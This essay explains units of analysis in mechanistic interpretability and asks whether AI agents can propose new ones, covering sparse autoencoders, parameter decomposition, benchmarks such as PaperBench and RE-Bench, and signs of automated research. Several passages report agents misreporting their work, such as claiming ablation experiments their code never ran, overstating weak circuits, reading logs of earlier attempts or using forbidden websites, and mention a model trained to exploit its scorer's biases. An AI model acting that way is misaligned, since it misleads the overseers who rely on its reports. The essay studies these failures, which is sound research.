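# Signs That Human Ideas No Longer Limit Interpretability Research

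## The units in which neural networks are described, and who has proposed them

Interpretability researchers study the inside of neural networks to explain why the networks produce the outputs they do. Engineers specify how a network trains, but they don't choose the millions or billions of internal numbers that training sets. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, researchers try to recover the computations that the network performs with those numbers. To do this, they need a unit of analysis, a kind of part into which they can divide the network, as an anatomist divides a body into organs. An explanation's ontology is the set of all the kinds of parts it uses.

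So far, people have proposed the kinds of units used to describe neural networks. Interpretability agents, which are language models that use tools to plan and run experiments on another model's internals, now do a growing share of the work that follows once the units are chosen. Whether these agents can also propose kinds of units is an open question. Judging it requires some knowledge of the units now in use, the faults that led researchers from one to the next, and where each idea came from.

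### Weights, activations and the three steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of numbers (matrices) and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The lists computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input. One of these lists, the residual stream, runs through the whole stack at each token position, and every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares studying activations alone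 to studying a program through its runtime variables without seeing the source code.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, breaks reverse engineering into three steps: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a well-known example from Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) divided the activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of parts and described one of them as standing for the Golden Gate Bridge. To validate a description, they checked whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the part was active, and whether changing the part's activity changed the model's behavior in a relevant way.

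The first step, dividing the network into units, constrains the other two. If a description fails its test, researchers can replace it with a better one. But if the units don't match the network's real structure, every description will be somewhat wrong, and the tests may not show why.

### Neurons, heads and circuits

The oldest unit is the neuron, a single number inside a layer, computed by taking a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and passing it through the nonlinear function. It is attractive because the network's design already defines where each unit begins and ends. The history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. It also describes how Karpathy and others found individual neurons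 in 2015 and 2016 that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths.

Attention heads are another ready-made unit. A head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, and each attention layer contains several heads. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" research programme, which treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. Work on language models followed. In 2022, for example, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. People devised all of these units before AI systems could have contributed much to the thinking.

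Problems with using the neuron as a unit appeared early. In 1986 Hinton discussed how a network can spread one concept over many neurons, and later researchers found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 researchers again disputed how serious this is. Attention heads have a similar problem, since one computation may be spread across several of them.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

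If the neuron is the wrong unit, one alternative is the direction. A feature is a direction in a network's activity taken to represent one concept, so a particular mixture of many neurons represents "Portuguese" and a different mixture of the same neurons represents "recipe". The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. This would explain why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated concepts.

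A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes a strength for every feature *i* in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

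$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

Training minimizes the average of the squared error plus a charge for every active feature:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|$$

The constant λ sets the price of using features, which pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few of them.

Two numbers can represent three concepts as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the dictionary holds three features that point 120 degrees apart: "bridge" at (1, 0), "Portuguese" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "recipe" at (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. A text about a bridge produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder's three products are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and the decoder returns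 2 × (1, 0), which matches the activation exactly. The loss is then only the sparsity penalty, 2λ. A Portuguese text about a bridge adds two units along each of those two directions, which gives (1, 1.73). The products are 1, 1 and −2, so the SAE picks out the correct two features but at half their true strength, and the squared error is about 1.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens. The researchers trace the method to dictionary learning, a much older technique, and to their own work on a one-layer model. Once they had this unit, they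 used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the proposed description of a feature matched about 1,000 pieces of text on which that feature was active.

### Components of the weights

Features also have faults, and Goodfire lists two. The first is that SAEs don't explain why features lie where they do relative to one another. The second, which researchers call feature splitting, is that a larger SAE on the same model yields more and finer features instead of converging on one true list. A deeper complaint is that an SAE describes what passes between the network's computations but doesn't explain the computations themselves.

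Parameter decomposition therefore divides the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) while at Apollo Research, a safety organization. It took a lot of compute to run and was very sensitive to its settings. Goodfire published a second version the same year, which was more stable but was tested only on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced the current version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) and applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

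Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. The subcomponents must sum to the original weights. For any given input, as few of them as possible should matter, and deleting the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged. A helper network assigns every subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each token. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by

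$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where *r* may be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 may take any strength at all. The earlier Goodfire version drew *r* at random. The newer one runs an optimizer that looks for the most damaging values of *r*, because Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition trained without such an adversary could break down, under badly chosen deletions, to worse than random output.

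Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports about 10,000 subcomponents for the model's 24 matrices. Some subcomponents capture attention computations that run across several heads. The team made the model predict shocked faces for all emoticons, without retraining it, by altering a subcomponent that responds to an emoticon's eyes. They also traced why the model continues "the princess lost" with "her". One pathway carries a female signal forward from "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of object pronouns.

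Such a method can succeed easily on a small model, and some doubt that it will carry over to larger ones. In the LessWrong comments on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader objected that the method relies on parts being active on only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, may be active nearly all the time. The reply was that the method had isolated a previous-token behavior that the model uses on almost every token, but that circuits active on every token would be hard to separate.

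Bushnaq and colleagues describe in unusual detail where the idea came from. They credit no AI system, and under "Conceptualisation" in their contributions statement they credit individual team members with the adversarial loss, the method of partial deletion across subsets of matrices, and even the shape of one activation function.

### Text and words in place of a dictionary

Two proposals from Anthropic in 2026 depart from the SAE in another way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) object that an SAE can express an activation only as a weighted sum of entries in a fixed dictionary, that the dictionary has unpredictable gaps, and that someone still has to work out what each entry means. Their natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with prose. One language model turns an activation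 into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. They train the pair with reinforcement learning to make the reconstructed activation match the original. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance.

In one test, the researchers took the activation at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet. Its text explanation indicated that the coming rhyme was "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. The explanations also contain false details, such as a named king who appears nowhere in the source text. They describe what an activation holds at one point but not the algorithm that produced it, so a text description is a less precise unit of analysis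 than a feature or a weight component.

An AI system also came closest to shaping the unit in this case. Without preparation, the first language model produced nonsense, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text passages and trained both halves on these first. The summaries were phrased as guesses about what a model reading the passages would be attending to. Their style, short paragraphs under topic headings, persisted through all later training, and the team concedes that they introduced unknown biases. But people wrote the prompt, which included a list of the types of feature Claude might mention. According to the acknowledgements, Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture in 2023.

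The other proposal is the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the logit lens, an older tool that applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate layer to see which words come out. The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and in early layers it mostly returns noise. The authors' Jacobian lens corrects for this. For each layer ℓ they compute

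$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect that a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* has on the final layer at the same or any later position *t′*, taken over a thousand prompts. Combined with the output step, the matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token: the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most.

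The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in activations, yet it has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Researchers asked the model to pick an item from a category, then replaced part of that item's representation with another item's. Replacing only the part inside the J-space put the substitute in the top five outputs on 59% of trials, against 5% for the much larger part outside. Some effect on output follows from the definition of the J-space, since the lens selects directions for that effect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes swaps that are harder to explain this way. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after "spider" was swapped for "ant", though neither word appears in the question or the answer. A single swap of "France" for "China" also changed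 the answers to separate questions about capital, language, continent and currency.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens works only for concepts with a single-token name and that it returns words without showing how they fit together. They state that Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey conceived the method. The wider idea of a workspace comes from a theory in neuroscience.

The stated inventors of the 2026 units are all human. These credits are imperfect evidence, because researchers who talked an idea through with a chatbot may not have thought to record it. But in statements this detailed, they would probably have mentioned an AI system that supplied the central idea for any of these units.

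### Seven levels of contribution

"AI does interpretability research" can mean anything from running a script to founding a school of thought. We can sort such contributions into seven levels by how much of the conceptual framework the contributor is given in advance.

| Level | Contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a specified experiment | Swap "France" for "China" in four given prompts and record the answers |
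| 2 | Describe a given unit | Read the texts on which one SAE feature is active and label it "Golden Gate Bridge" |
| 3 | Find an instance of a known kind of unit | Locate the "Portuguese" feature in an SAE dictionary |
| 4 | Improve the method that extracts the unit | Change SAE training so that fewer features are dead |
| 5 | Propose a mechanism in existing terms | Explain "her" after "the princess lost" by two pathways of weight components |
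| 6 | Propose a new kind of unit | Divide the weights into components instead of dividing activity into features |
| 7 | Choose the question that units must serve | Ask which internal representations a model is able to report |

Claude 3 Opus worked at level 2 when it rated feature descriptions. Agents have since tried level 4, and their targets have included SAEs.

Levels 3 and 6 both end with somebody finding something, but they differ in kind, not just in difficulty. Looking for the "Portuguese" feature assumes that the network represents Portuguese as a direction in its activity. The possible answers are the entries of the dictionary, so an agent that searches all 34 million of them perfectly can still return only an entry or a report that none fits. It cannot return the answer that Portuguese has no direction of its own and exists only in how certain weights combine. Someone has to define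 a different set of candidates before any search can return that answer.

When a search fails, the cause can also be unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and asked the agent to find the root cause. With an SAE, the agent cited features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general concept of exploiting the scorer. With a natural language autoencoder, agents could find explanations that explicitly mentioned the concept. Features may be the wrong unit for such a concept, but it is equally possible that the SAE had the wrong training data, because in earlier work agents succeeded with an SAE whose training texts included documents about the biases. An agent at level 4 would retrain the SAE. To reach level 6, it would have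 to question whether features are the right unit and propose a specific alternative.

The border between improving a unit and proposing a new one is not always sharp. The later versions of parameter decomposition took considerable invention, but they are level 4 because they improve a unit that Braun and colleagues had already proposed. The Jacobian lens by itself is a refinement of the logit lens, but the J-space is level 6 because of the added claim that reportable directions form a distinct part of the network. A new unit can also build on older ideas, as SAEs did with a technique from sparse coding that dates back to the 1990s. An agent that borrowed an idea from another science and made it work inside a network would have as good a claim to level 6 as the people who did the same.

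## What it means for human ideas to be the bottleneck, and six signs that they no longer are

An interpretability project needs ideas about what to look for, people or agents to run the experiments, computing power, and someone to check the results. The bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if there were more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that, in AI research generally, which input this is depends on how well the others can substitute for it. If an agent can try ten thousand crude guesses in the time a person needs for one good one, experiments partly replace ideas. But more experiments don't replace ideas if no number of experiments on features would ever lead to the idea of dividing up the weights instead.

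### How faster experiments make ideas scarce

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors, gives the arithmetic. Suppose a share *h* of a project's time goes on human ideas, and agents do everything else *s* times faster. The speed-up of the whole project is

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them thinking of ideas. Agents that work ten times faster cut the other 90 days to 9, so the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is about 5.3. Human thinking now takes up about 53% of the time, up from 10%. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the 10 days of thinking, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

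Before the agents arrived, halving the time spent on ideas would have saved 5 days, and halving the time spent on everything else would have saved 45. With the agents, the same changes would save 5 days and 4.5 days. Ideas are now narrowly the bottleneck, although people think no more slowly than before.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-assisted work. The part that is hard to speed up is the share of decisions that an agent can't infer from what it already knows. Liang separately counts the effort of checking the output, correcting it and dividing up the task. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were new to the agent, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the project still doubled the total human effort. Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and says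 they could fail if an agent learned during a project, and so needed less and less guidance, or had aims of its own, and so needed no specification.

The formula takes *h* as given, but the question here is how far *h* can fall, and nobody has measured that. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the published estimates measure how people spend their time now, not the minimum that has to stay human. Researchers who spend a tenth of a project on ideas might be able to hand over most of that tenth to AI, or none of it.

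### Three ways for human ideas to stop being the bottleneck

Human ideas can stop being the bottleneck because agents supply the ideas, because another input runs short first, or because researchers give up the goal that needed the ideas. Only the first would mean that agents had taken over the design of units. The three are easy to confuse because in each case hiring another inventive researcher would add little to output.

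Supplying an idea includes picking it out from the bad ones. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected ideas to be harder to automate than experiments, and many named creativity as the missing part. Two instead reasoned that AI systems can produce plenty of ideas but struggle to tell which are good. If an agent proposes a hundred units and a person has to find the one worth using, the person still contributes much of the idea.

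Compute could run short first, though *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that limits on compute would prevent a runaway acceleration if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. A similar doubt applies to interpretability, since parameter decomposition has so far been scaled only to a small language model.

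Checking results could also become the bottleneck. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk that the AI safety organization FAR.AI published in November 2025, University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan argued that this had already happened in automated interpretability. He called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some compute, and researchers can test a claim by intervening on the model. General-purpose agents would already look for a circuit on request, but people lacked a reason to trust the result. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether its parts appeared in a list. Agents sometimes claimed to have deleted components to test their role, but their code contained no such experiment. Tan's group was building a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to check whether the first had followed its plan, whether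 another agent could reproduce the findings, and whether they carried over to new cases. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to evaluate the evaluator.

Three months later, the group published results in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). They ran MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments, caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and raised 51 issues they had missed. When the researchers stopped it from running the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The human comparison is weak, because the experts were three of the paper's co-authors and only one of them examined each project. Still, a good part of this checking looks automatable. The checklist covers whether code runs, whether it supports the claims and whether findings generalize.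 Bai and colleagues leave novelty and framing to human reviewers, so an agent could pass every item with a careful study of the wrong kind of model part.

If Tan was right, ideas had stopped being the bottleneck even though agents had supplied no new units. Work outside interpretability shows how quickly a backlog can build up. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field in optimization theory or physical science, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks they had 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs. At three working days each, one person would need more than seven months to review all 53. Here the agents did supply the ideas, but nobody can say how good they are until someone has reviewed them.

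A laboratory that gives up on full decomposition and turns to tools like probes needs fewer new units, whether people or AI would have invented them. Probes are simple classifiers that look for one property in a network's activity. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to them.

### Six signs

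Each of the following observations would be some evidence that agents now supply the ideas, provided that researchers make the right comparison.

| Sign | Observation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human ideas add nothing when supplied | The same agents with and without researchers' ideas, with compute and reviewing time to spare |
| 2 | Agents recover a human idea withheld from them | The same agents without the evidence that led people to the idea |
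| 3 | Agents choose questions as well as experts | Choices by both from the same information, judged blind and by later results |
| 4 | Agents drop a human unit on evidence, unprompted | Similar cases in which the unit is adequate |
| 5 | An agent's unit beats existing ones on tests set beforehand | The best existing units, with equal compute and tuning |
| 6 | Other researchers adopt it | Human-proposed units of similar age and publicity |

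An agent could show the first three signs while working entirely with features and circuits, so they are weaker evidence of new units than the last three.

Human ideas may add nothing because compute or reviewing time has run out, so the comparison requires a surplus of both. The ideas may also be poor, or the agents may ignore them. The measure of success may also miss what the ideas add. Researchers have added human ideas to agents' work on improving a method against a fixed score, but such a score may not reflect the value of a new unit.

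It is hard to test whether a model can recover a withheld idea, because most models have already read about it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it arrived at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes some similar attempts. Given a description of the photoelectric effect, a model trained on texts from before 1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it failed most of the time. Another model, with a cutoff of 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later material had evidently leaked into its training. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead strips known discoveries of their technical vocabulary and presents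 them as puzzles, though a model may still recognize the discovery.

Agents can also come across the answer during the test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, asked agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds, and some tried to read the logs of earlier attempts. In interpretability, Bai and colleagues asked an agent to replicate a well-known circuit. The agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent had memorized the published conclusion.

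It is hard to judge fairly how well an AI chooses research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers favorably or as borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. The questions were also not entirely the agent's, because people had set the research area in one or two sentences, and the kind of research it produced shifted with those sentences. Later results would be a better standard than reviewers' opinions, but they take years. Citations are the obvious substitute, but *TastyBench*, a test of research judgment that used them, describes them as probably a flawed proxy.

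An agent would show the fourth sign if, after failing to find a concept in an SAE, it reported that features were the wrong kind of part and explained why. The comparison includes cases where the unit is adequate, to catch an agent that blames the unit whenever a search fails. An agent that reports a problem with features might also be repeating published complaints about SAEs or have misread a software error. Most of the evidence so far suggests that agents don't show this sign. In one of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined, deleting the circuit that an agent had identified did only 0.73 times as much damage as deleting random parts, but the agent still presented the circuit as important. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists poor backtracking from dead ends and uncreative responses to design flaws among agents' recurring failures.

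For the fifth sign, researchers need to say in advance what a better unit would do. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer two conditions for a useful new concept π. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to a task *f* that a fixed amount of search can find using existing concepts, and *L′*(*f*) the same length once π is available. Over a family of tasks *F*, the first condition is

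$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f)$$

where *L*(π) is the length of π's own definition. In other words, the concept has to repay the cost of defining it. The second condition is that some tasks go from having no findable solution, which counts as infinite length, to having one. Suppose ten behaviors each take 50 lines to explain in terms of features. A new unit takes 60 lines to define and shortens every explanation to 30, so the total falls from 500 lines to 360. If it also lets researchers explain an eleventh behavior that had defeated them, it meets both conditions. The first inequality is informative only for tasks that people could already solve, because a single infinite term on the right would let almost any concept pass.

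Zhang reports a case that shows why the concept must work across a family of tasks. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's mechanics. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

An agent could still win on such tests by using extra compute, or by luck if it tried thousands of candidates and submitted the best. New tests on networks it has never seen would show whether it was lucky, but recognizing an old unit under a new name would still take an expert who knows the literature.

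Adoption by other researchers is hard to fake over many years, but a famous laboratory or convenient software can produce it in the short run. A lack of adoption means little at first. Tan argues in the essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025) that scientists with limited attention might never notice a real breakthrough among millions of AI-generated papers. Cao and Yang add that much of a new concept's value appears only in the later work it makes possible.

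### Four false signs

A rising number of papers is the most visible false sign. Tan notes that scientific progress has stayed level or even slowed while the number of publications has risen dramatically. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from AI systems they had told to be original. On a measure of distance in meaning, the ideas were 0.322 from the papers the systems started with, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work. The ideas also covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. Four of the five models were small open-weight ones, so these results are little evidence about the strongest agents. Common keywords also measure popularity, so an agent with a really new unit might match few of them. But the study shows that a very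 large number of ideas can stay close to the papers they started from.

Better labels for old units are useful and also prove nothing here, because they leave the dictionary with the entries it had before.

A higher score on a metric that people chose doesn't show that human ideas have stopped being the bottleneck, even though it looks like an objective win, because whoever chose the metric has already decided what a good unit should do. For example, an agent rewarded for the share of variance it explained would have discarded the J-space, which accounts for little of the variance. Cao and Yang rank AI systems on four levels and put AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs against a fixed test, on the second lowest, because its language and its standard of success come from outside the system. As of July 2026 they found no clear example of the top level, where a system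 would revise both. The fifth sign also relies on tests that people chose, but those tests should measure whether an explanation predicts or controls the network's output, whatever parts it uses, and the agent should have no chance to optimize against them.

The last false sign is that an idea was retrieved from old literature. This one is the most disputed, because people also invent by recombining what they have read, as they did with SAEs and the J-space. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the same point about science in general, citing an analysis of almost 18 million papers in which the most cited ones combined conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work. They think a result should be judged by whether it is correct, new and useful, which people can check without knowing who produced it. One of their examples is an unreleased Claude model that, in August 2026, raised the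 share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%.

Others think recombination has a ceiling. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can generalize from data and may be able to deduce consequences from premises, but are structurally unable to form the new premises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses a related hypothesis called the abstraction barrier. It describes a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, and considers it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. That may be right, but it is a thought experiment, and the small historical models trained so far can't settle it. There is some evidence against a hard ceiling. According to Zhang, Mullainathan regards AI's refutation of an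 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 as a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced small new abstractions while also drawing on ideas already in the literature. Part of the supposed barrier is also that testing new concepts against the physical world is slow, but in interpretability, agents can usually test them on the network itself.

People borrow ideas too, so retrieval is a false sign only when the literature already contains the whole proposal. An agent that finds a forgotten paper on splitting up a network's weights and repeats its recommendation has done a literature search. If the agent instead takes a technique from ecology, works out what it would mean for activations, and uses it to explain behaviors that features could not, it has proposed a unit of analysis. The difference is whether someone who had read the same sources would still have had a step to work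 out.

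## What PaperBench and RE-Bench measure, and what they leave out

Developers use standard tests, or benchmarks, to measure how much AI research an agent can do. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents replicate published papers. In RE-Bench, from the evaluation organization METR, they improve a piece of machine-learning engineering under a time limit. In both, people supply the problem before the agent starts. Scores on such benchmarks have risen quickly, but what we can infer from them about new units of analysis depends on which decisions the agent still has to make.

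### Replicating a paper from its text

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce from scratch the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each agent had a paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and a computer with one graphics processor. It could not use the authors' code and had to write its own, along with a script to run everything. The researchers then ran that script on a fresh machine, which made it harder for an agent to pass off typed-in numbers as results. They also searched the logs for forbidden websites and gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

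One of the original authors of each paper helped to write its rubric, a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is a broad demand, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and each level below divides it into narrower ones, until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The items at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. A leaf either passes or fails. Some leaves are about whether the code looks correct, some about whether it ran, and some about whether its output matches the paper. The score *s* of any requirement higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it:

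$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights *w* reflect how important each part is to the paper, not how hard it is to do.

Suppose a paper reports a feature for toxic language and shows that deleting it makes a model more polite. The rubric has one branch for finding the feature, with weight 3, and a second for deleting it, with weight 1. Each branch has three leaves: correct code (weight 1), a completed run (weight 1) and a matching result (weight 2). An agent writes correct code for both branches, but only the search runs to completion, and it finds a different feature. The first branch scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the second scores 1/4 = 0.25. The total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, although the agent has reproduced neither result.

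The original results looked much like this. The table shows average scores in percent, overall and for each type of leaf.

| | Overall | Correct code | Completed runs | Matching results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, unable to stop early | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| People, best of three attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

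OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% without matching any results, and even the human participants matched few. Writing most of the code for a paper is real work, so o1's score still has some meaning, but it doesn't mean o1 replicated a quarter of the research.

The grading adds some uncertainty. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, at about $66 per paper. They compared its grades with human ones on partial replications of five papers. It scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both wrong passes and missed ones, against 0.49 for random grading. It scored highest when judging whether results matched (0.94) and lowest when judging whether code was correct (0.72), where the agents earned most of their points.

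The human participants were eight current or former doctoral students in machine learning, who were allowed to use AI assistants. On three papers, their best attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. This comparison slightly favors the participants because it sets the best of three human attempts against an average for o1. o1 led at the start, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The participants gained little in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook o1 after about a day.

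These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Starace and colleagues expected better results from better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working.

One of the 20 papers is about interpretability. It studies what DPO, a method for training a model on people's preferences, changes inside a language model to make it less toxic. The rubric has 96 leaves, 16 of them for matching results. The best set-up, o1 without the option to stop early, averaged 30.3% over three runs, which ranged from 19.7% to 44.0%. This was somewhat above o1's average for all 20 papers, so there is no sign that interpretability was unusually hard for agents to replicate, though one paper is very little evidence. The agents didn't have to work out what to look for inside the model, because they had the paper.

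### Improving a score against the clock

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in November 2024, consists of seven open-ended research engineering tasks. According to Starace and colleagues, it differs from PaperBench mainly because most of its tasks give the agent a scoring function, a program that measures how well its current solution works. The agent can use this to test each change and keep the ones that improve the score. An agent on PaperBench never sees the rubric, so it has to judge its own progress.

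Agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had more time. The PaperBench runs suggest why. A model can write and test a first solution while a person is still getting to know the problem. Later progress depends more on noticing that an approach has stalled and switching to another, and the models of that time were bad at this. Starace and colleagues found that the models could write multi-step plans but failed to carry them out, and that none worked out how best to use the limited time.

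Anthropic uses a test of the same form whenever it releases a model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives a program for training a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists the average speed-ups in *Automating AI Research*: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

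The human figure measures only how long a person needs to reach a fourfold improvement, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. Even so, Anthropic has good reason to call the result superhuman for this part of research. In less than a year, agents went from doing worse than a person given a working day to doing 13 times better. The problems agents had with longer tasks in 2024 no longer hold them back when they can measure every step.

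To compare or combine such tasks, evaluators convert raw results to a common scale, and the choice of scale decides what a perfect score means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two examples. In the NanoGPT test, an agent has to train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible, and its score is

$$\frac{t_{baseline} - t_{trial}}{t_{baseline}}$$

with negative values counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it cuts a 100-minute training run to under 28 minutes. A score of 100% would mean training the model in no time at all. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours to improve a partly trained model, and its score is

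$$\frac{S_{trial} - S_{base}}{S_{instruct} - S_{base}}$$

where *S<sub>base</sub>* is the result of the model it started with and *S<sub>instruct</sub>* that of a finished reference version. If the starting model gets 20 on some test and the reference gets 60, an agent that reaches 50 scores 0.75. Scores stop at 1, so an agent that reaches 80 does no better than one that reaches 60. A perfect score is impossible on the NanoGPT scale, while on the PostTrainBench scale it means catching up with a model that already exists.

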